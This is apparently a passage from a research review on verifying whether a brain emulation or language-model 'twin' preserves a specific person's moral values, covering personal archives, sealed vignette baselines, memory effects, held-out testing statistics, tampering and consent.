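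In another study, 348 people uploaded their ChatGPT histories, and a language model summarized each person in 20 lines. The participants then chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and language-model agents chose from the same list with and without the summaries. Agents without the summary picked much more popular items than the participants did. Agents with the summary picked less popular items than the participants, so the personal data did not push their choices toward popular items. It did make their choices somewhat narrower in theme than the participants' own.

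An agent can make unusual choices without resembling the particular person it models. Matz and colleagues checked whether agents made rarer picks for participants with rarer tastes, and agents that relied on chat histories mostly did not. The match was much better when the agents saw the person's other choices of the same kind, such as films they had already picked. The chat summaries seem to have made the agents' picks more unusual in general, without reflecting how unusual each person's tastes were.

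The narrowness may come partly from aiming for accuracy. Suppose a man gives to seven out of ten street collectors, with no discernible pattern. A twin that always gives will match him 70% of the time. A twin that gives at random to seven out of ten will match him only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although it behaves more like him. The twin that always gives will therefore score higher on a test that counts only matches. *Answering the persona* suggests that future systems may need to estimate the expected answer and generate realistic individual deviations from it in separate steps.

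In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) note that simulated users tend to resemble one generic user. Their remedy is to write a description of a person, simulate that person's conversation with an AI assistant, compare it with the real one and revise the description. Ten rounds of this raised the average similarity, as judged by a language model, from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10. The score reflects how people phrase requests and react to replies. If someone were curt with a chatbot but very patient with a child, the method would capture only the curtness.

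In a small test, *Evaluating the Role of Context Representations in the Behavioral Fidelity* (Boratto, Geninatti Cossatin and Mauro, 2026) used different kinds of user description to simulate food ratings and reviews, then compared the results with those of real users. Lists of traits alone captured preferences poorly. Free text better preserved how strongly people felt, and combining the two worked best.

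Purchases are the clearest examples of real decisions in these records. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) describes a retail customer's twin that learns from shopping baskets, including the price and discount of each item. The customer paid for everything in the basket, and price changes provide some of the variation that an experimenter would otherwise have to create. But shopping rarely requires a choice between honesty and loyalty. Neither these projects nor Guo and colleagues' test on private messages compares a twin's choices with moral decisions the same person made in ordinary life.

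### Predicting a patient's wishes

Medicine offers a practical reason to compare predictions about the individual with predictions about the average person. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to say what treatment the patient would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives correctly predicted patients' preferences about 68% of the time. Some bioethicists therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of demographically similar people.

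Critics objected that the program uses the wrong kind of evidence because, even if it were right more often than relatives, it would treat the patient as a typical member of a group and ignore the patient's own values and reasons. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor in 2024, a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions and personal writing. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for the individual and would better reflect the patient's own reasons.

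The experiments with twins cast doubt on this reply. A model given hundreds of facts about a person can still answer much as it would from demographic facts alone. The personalized predictor would then have the same fault as the original one, and the fault would be harder to notice because a family might trust a prediction more if it used the patient's turns of phrase. On the vaccine question, the twins accepted a risky medical intervention far more often than people did. A predictor with the same tendency would consent to treatment for many patients who would have refused it.

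Earlier treatment decisions are the most promising part of the proposal, because twins did best when they had answers closely related to the question. But many patients have never faced a decision like the one their relatives now have to make, and their emails may not mention the subject.

In their article, Earp and colleagues argue for a personalized predictor but do not test one. Researchers could test one with patients who can still make their own decisions. They could ask these patients which treatments they would accept, repeat the questions some months later, and compare how well the personalized predictor, relatives, the demographic predictor and the majority baseline predict the answers. The most informative cases would be patients who refuse a treatment that most people like them would accept.

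## How records and tests could be used together to check an emulation

There appears to be no established protocol for checking an emulation's values against a personal archive and a set of tests, and the battery that Linssen and Koene propose mostly measures abilities. Anyone designing a procedure has to reason from research with living people on archives, tests and twins.

Since archives offer more coverage and tests offer more control, an examiner could use a person's archive to decide what to test.

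### A baseline built from both

An examiner could read thirty years of messages and diaries belonging to the woman who protected her brother and reported her employer, and note each time she had to choose between two things she cared about, who was involved, what she did and what she lost as a result. Major choices will be rare, but smaller ones may involve the same conflict. She may have told her parents that her brother was ill when he was drunk, or lent him money without telling her husband. If family loyalty conflicts with honesty 25 times in the archive and privacy conflicts with safety only once, most of the test should be about loyalty and honesty.

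The examiner then turns each recurring conflict into a set of vignettes, short written cases that differ in one circumstance at a time. In one set, someone has stolen money at work. The thief is her brother or a colleague, the victim is a large firm or a pensioner, and people either will or won't learn that she knew. Her answers to the eight combinations show which circumstances change her decision. For conflicts about giving or sharing money, the examiner can add anonymous games like the one that distinguished Anna from Ben.

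She answers everything twice, some months apart, to measure her retest consistency. A few hundred other people also answer the vignettes, so that the examiner can find the vignettes where her answer differs from the most common one.

The examiner dates all this material, because the person may no longer hold an opinion from 1995, and seals it before the scan. To seal a file, the examiner uses a program to compute its hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one letter of the file. The examiner then gives the hash to several independent parties, such as a notary and a university library. Decades later, anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the original to see whether the file has changed.

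The baseline also needs a scoring rule. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) argues that a copy should match the range of responses a person might have given, and should not be compared with a single later act of the original. Brunet borrows the distinction between weather and climate, and defines a person's climate as the probability of each response given their history and situation. If the woman would lend her brother money 75% of the time, one refusal by her emulation is weak evidence of a mismatch, because she would refuse 25% of the time herself. An accurate emulation would refuse all of four independent requests only 0.4% of the time.

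### What the emulation remembers

A faithful emulation would remember the tests the person took. If it repeats an answer, it may still hold the value behind the answer, or it may only remember giving it. A faulty emulation with intact memories but weaker loyalty could pass by remembering that it used to side with its brother. Decisions in the person's records raise the same problem, especially if the person wrote about them in a diary and reread it.

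Survey researchers also worry about this, because remembered answers make people look more consistent than they are. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite experiments in which people correctly repeated about 61% of their answers after 20 minutes and about 40% after two weeks. They asked 3,809 members of a German panel to reproduce answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases, and 34% of those answers were right. When they said they did not remember, 27% of their guesses were right, because their opinion had not changed or they were lucky. If memory explains the difference of seven percentage points, it accounts for only about 2% of all the answers (0.31 × 0.07).

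Those questions were about environmental awareness, and a dilemma about one's brother is probably harder to forget. Still, the result suggests leaving at least several months between the baseline and the scan. Time in storage does not weaken the woman's memory of the tests. If she took them a week before she died, a faithful emulation would start with week-old memories of them, even fifty years later. Since few people know when they will die, she could take a new version of the tests every year or two.

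The examiner can also reduce the problem by giving the emulation new cases with the same structure as the old ones. If she decided whether to report her brother for theft, the emulation could decide whether to report a cousin for insurance fraud. But two cases may look alike to the examiner and not to her. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people took the same stance on two versions of one trade-off hardly more often than if they had answered at random. The examiner should therefore try many pairs of cases on other people first and keep the pairs that most of them decide the same way. She answers one case from each pair before the scan, and the emulation answers the other. If people decide the two cases alike 80% of the time, an emulation that matches her answers 80% of the time has done as well as could be expected.

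*The Situated Identity Test* (2026), which aims to distinguish an AI system's lasting identity from imitation of a persona, also relies on held-out questions. It scores different abilities separately, and two of the scores would be useful here. The first measures whether the system rejects false premises. If the emulation is asked why she lied to the police for her brother in 2011, when she didn't, it should object, whereas an imitation might invent a reason. This checks memory more than values. The second measures what the system discloses to whom, and could show whether the emulation still keeps a friend's secret from her husband.

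Minor choices that she has forgotten are useful in a different way, because the emulation cannot repeat them from memory and has to choose again. Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, had 35 students choose between pairs of odors they had rated as almost equally pleasant. A week later, the students made the same choice in 82% of the pairs for which they had remembered their choice and 79% of the pairs for which they had forgotten it, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Preferences, at least for smells, can therefore be stable even when people do not remember acting on them.

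Remembering a choice may also change the preference itself. After choosing between two things they like equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Coppin and colleagues found this shift even for forgotten choices. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, dispute such findings. Someone who rates Greece and Spain equally and then picks Greece may already have liked Greece slightly more, so her next rating will tend to favor Greece even if her preference hasn't changed. To account for this, Chammat and colleagues compared the shift when people chose between the two ratings with the shift when they gave both ratings before choosing. The shift was larger when the choice came between the ratings, but only for choices that people remembered. This was true of both healthy adults and 12 patients with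 poor memory.

If this holds for moral choices, the baseline tests may change the values they measure. A woman who remembers saying that she would report her brother may come to care more about honesty. A faithful emulation would share that change, so her answers from the last sitting are a better standard than those from the first.

The examiner would have trouble finding out which choices the emulation has forgotten, because people's claims to remember are a poor guide, as the German panel showed. It is better to present the choice first and ask about memory afterward, so the question doesn't prompt a search for the old answer. The larger drawback is that people forget choices that mattered little to them, so forgotten choices can show whether she would still tip generously, but not whether she would still protect her brother.

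The examiner can also collect and seal predictions before the scan. A close friend, or a rule fitted to the person's answers, predicts what she would do in cases she never sees, so the emulation has no earlier answer to remember. If the emulation departs from a prediction, the predictor may have been wrong, so the examiner needs to know how often the same predictor was right about her while she was alive.

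Engineers might someday be able to block an emulation's memories of the baseline during a test, but this could change its choices. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for remembering events. In one dilemma, a submarine captain must decide whether to shoot a dying crew member so that the others have enough oxygen. In dilemmas like this, the patients were less likely than healthy men to approve of killing one person to save several. The patients said they had followed their emotional instinct, and McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients had trouble picturing the scene and its consequences.

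Blocking a few specific memories is much less drastic than damaging the hippocampus, and values can survive severe memory loss. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of patients with such damage, quotes a description of the amnesic H.M. as altruistic, with "beliefs, desires and values that are always present". But the description is anecdotal, and nobody knows how selectively engineers could block a memory. New cases with a tested structure seem to be the best main method, and forgotten choices and sealed predictions can serve as additional checks.

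### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Engineers will probably have to adjust an emulation after the first attempt. In Wiley's summary of the 2018 workshop, Koene describes a cycle of estimating the model's parameters, validating the model and correcting it. Linssen and Koene also want behavioral tests to guide design decisions, such as how much biological detail to include. This is a sensible use of tests, but tests used this way can no longer provide independent evidence that the finished emulation is faithful.

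If engineers adjust the emulation until it forgives everyone the woman forgave in her letters, its agreement with the letters only shows that the adjustment worked. Many different settings could produce the same agreement, and some would make the emulation forgive people she would never have forgiven. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual precaution for neural data, testing the model on recorded activity that wasn't used to build it.

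Choosing among finished versions is also a kind of tuning. Suppose engineers make 20 versions that would each match the woman on 70% of decisions in the long run, and compare them on 50 test decisions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will appear to match her on about 82% of decisions but will match her on only about 70% of new ones.

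Making many versions also raises a moral problem. Koene's *From Structure to Self* (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical issues. If the rejected versions are conscious, each may be a person who does not want to be deleted.

An independent party should therefore divide the baseline before anyone builds the emulation, giving one part to the engineers for tuning and keeping the other sealed. It should divide the records by event, not by document. If a woman quarrels with her brother, her letter about the quarrel, her diary entry and his angry reply all reveal what she did, so if the engineers get one, all three belong in the tuning part. Once an examiner has reported the result on the sealed part and the engineers have made changes in response, that part is tuning data too. A long archive is useful because it can supply several sealed parts.

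### A twin as a go-between

The examiner will eventually run out of decisions that the woman made before the scan, but a language-model twin could answer new questions indefinitely. The examiner might therefore be tempted to measure how often the twin's answers match the woman's while she is alive, then how often they match the emulation's, and treat similar rates as a sign that the emulation is faithful.

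Suppose the twin matches her on 70% of 200 decisions and is then compared with the emulation on 200 others. Each rate has a margin of chance, and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.046

At the 95% confidence level, the two rates must differ by 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 percentage points, before the examiner can tell them apart. The twin could match the emulation on between about 61% and 79% of decisions without the examiner detecting a difference. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 decisions in each set. The calculation also assumes that the sets are equally difficult, so the examiner should assign decisions to them at random.

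More decisions would not fix a worse problem. Suppose all the decisions have two options, and the twin would match both the woman and the emulation on exactly 70 out of the same 100. Each of them departs from the twin 30 times, but not necessarily on the same decisions:

| Where the woman and the emulation depart from the twin | Decisions on which they agree with each other |
|---|---|
| On the same 30 decisions | 100 |
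| Independently of each other | 58 |
| Never on the same decision | 40 |

In the last case, the woman and her emulation disagree on 60 of 100 decisions, yet the twin agrees with each of them equally often. She might differ from the twin by protecting her family, while the emulation differs by being harsh to strangers. The examiner cannot tell which row applies, because the woman is no longer there to answer the questions the emulation was asked.

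If a twin matches the records and the tests on a fraction a of decisions each, the records and tests can still disagree with each other on up to 2(1 − a) of the decisions. A twin that is 95% accurate would limit the disagreement to 10%, but the twins that researchers have tested on people's decisions are far less accurate.

A twin is more useful for showing where the woman is unusual. If she differed from it mainly by siding with relatives, the examiner can pose new cases about relatives and see whether the emulation differs in the same direction. An emulation that gives the same answers as the twin on these cases has probably lost that tendency, even if its overall match rate has not changed.

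### Changes that uploading itself may cause

An emulation could also differ from the original because of what has happened to it. Linssen and Koene write that leaving a biological body behind could reasonably change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals, which would confound any comparison with earlier tests. They suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload, under defined conditions, to focus on changes caused by the new substrate before the person's view of themselves has had time to shift.

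This is good advice, but the first hours may be a bad time to judge anyone's values, because the emulation will have just learned that its original body is dead and that strangers can switch it off. It would be better to test soon and then repeat the tests with new cases over the following months. An error in the reconstruction should usually show from the start, while an adaptation to the new life should tend to grow. If the woman gave away 8% of her income and her emulation chooses 2% on the first day, an error is a serious possibility. If it starts at 8% and drifts to 2% over three years, it may have changed its mind, as a living person could.

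Some immediate changes will not be errors. An emulation that no longer needs food or a pension may see money differently within minutes. Examiners can partly control for this by using vignettes to ask what it would do with its old salary, rent and family obligations. If there are ever many emulations, examiners can also compare them. A shift that appears in nearly all of them is more likely to come from uploading, or from a fault in the shared method, than from an error in one person's scan.

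The emulation's own opinion will not show whether it is faithful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, quotes a respondent who noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. However, an unfaithful emulation of the same person might also be enthusiastic.

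Relatives and friends may notice changes that the tests miss. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease. Loss of the patient's moral faculty did more than loss of memory to make caregivers feel that the patient had become someone else. But Brunet knows of no study in which people interacted with a copy of someone for weeks or months to see when they would detect the copy. Relatives might also be too eager to recognize the person they lost.

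An examiner could restore the emulation to a saved state and repeat a question without the emulation remembering the first time. But Brunet conjectures that a system may act with less caution and commitment if it knows that somebody can undo the consequences. An emulation that knew it could be restored might therefore take risks that the woman would have refused, and the examiner could wrongly attribute the difference to an error in the scan.

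### Imitations and evidence from inside

Critics can object that a good enough imitation could pass any behavioral test. Suppose a company loses part of the woman's scan and fills the gap with a language model trained on her archive. The result might talk about her brother just as she did and decide most of the vignettes as she would. Sealed new cases make passing harder, because the imitation cannot look up the answers, but not impossible.

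How much this matters depends on what the emulation is for. Someone who only wants a trustworthy manager for a charitable fund may be satisfied if the emulation makes the right decisions, however it makes them, but someone who hopes to survive as the emulation will want more. Koene points out that the criteria for success depend on assumptions about the nature of the mind.

Even the founder of the charitable fund has reason to care how the emulation works internally. No test can include every situation the emulation will face, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a simulation to do worse than an emulation in novel ones. If the emulation decides for the same internal reasons as the woman did, the examiner has better grounds for expecting it to decide as she would in untested situations.

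Zanichelli and colleagues call for checks that go beyond predicting neural activity and also test how a system responds when researchers disturb part of it in a controlled way. Engineers could silence a region of an emulation and see whether the emulation's choices change as a human's would. McCormick and colleagues note that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, whereas they found that people with hippocampal damage were less willing. If silencing these regions left all of an emulation's moral choices unchanged, something other than the reconstructed brain might be producing them. However, the human evidence is limited, and silencing parts of a possibly conscious emulation would need a strong justification.

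Examiners would also like to compare the emulation's activity with recordings from the living brain. Koene asked in his second talk at the 2018 workshop how detailed such recordings would have to be to validate an emulation, but Wiley's summary doesn't include an answer. Recordings of single neurons in humans currently come only from clinical settings and cover only tiny parts of the brain.

Internal evidence cannot replace behavioral tests either. Internal checks can show that the reconstructed brain is producing the choices, but Linssen and Koene explain that researchers cannot yet generally decode the meaning of neurons' firing. An examiner therefore could not tell from a match in firing patterns whether the emulation still puts her brother before the truth, and would need behavioral tests to check whether it still chooses as she would.

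### Tampering, consent and other people's secrets

Many people may have reasons to alter a baseline. The woman may want to look kinder than she is, her heirs may inherit only if the emulation fails, and the company that built it will want it to pass. A hash reveals changes made after sealing, but it cannot show that the contents were honest or complete to begin with. The independent parties should keep copies of the file as well as the hash, because a lost file cannot be recovered from its hash. They should also keep the sealed cases away from the emulation and its operators. Linssen and Koene warn that attackers could break into the platform that runs an emulation, so the examiner needs evidence that nobody changed the emulation between tests.

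Brunet proposes that people who let researchers copy them should give informed consent to how widely and for how long their data will be used, and be able to revoke that consent. He also proposes that researchers protect the interviews and eventually destroy them. A value baseline has to last much longer than an ordinary study, so its owner could have it destroyed when a condition is met, such as the end of testing, instead of on a set date. She should also name someone to make decisions about it after her death. The emulation cannot simply take over this role, because nobody knows whether it has her values until the tests are complete, and a faulty one might agree to anything or destroy the evidence against it.

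Laws on digital replicas address only part of this. In June 2026, the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The bill defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. This definition seems to exclude a twin that only writes text, but it could cover one that speaks in the woman's voice. According to PYMNTS, the committee also added procedures for the rights of recently deceased people.

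Some states already have their own laws. WashU Law's *Intellectual Property* describes a California law against using digital replicas of dead performers commercially without consent. The United Kingdom has no general right to one's image or personality. The law firm CMS calls the protections there a patchwork, which includes data protection and defamation law. Someone who plans a baseline should therefore give written permission for the use of her voice and likeness as well as her papers.

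The woman's permission does not cover everyone else in the archive. Ten years of messages with her sister may reveal the sister's medical history and how her marriage ended, and the sister wrote half of them. The examiner could ask the sister for consent, replace names, or keep only a description of each conflict and what the woman did. If the examiner hashes each message separately, the sister can later have one removed, and the examiner can still verify that the rest are unchanged. The examiner should record that messages were removed, because they may be the ones in which the woman behaved worst.

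Deleting a message from the archive would not delete a faithful emulation's memory of it. Linssen and Koene expect that outsiders could read an emulation's memories comparatively easily, since they could inspect all of its neural activity. The sister may therefore need protection from the people who run the emulation as well as from those who keep the archive.
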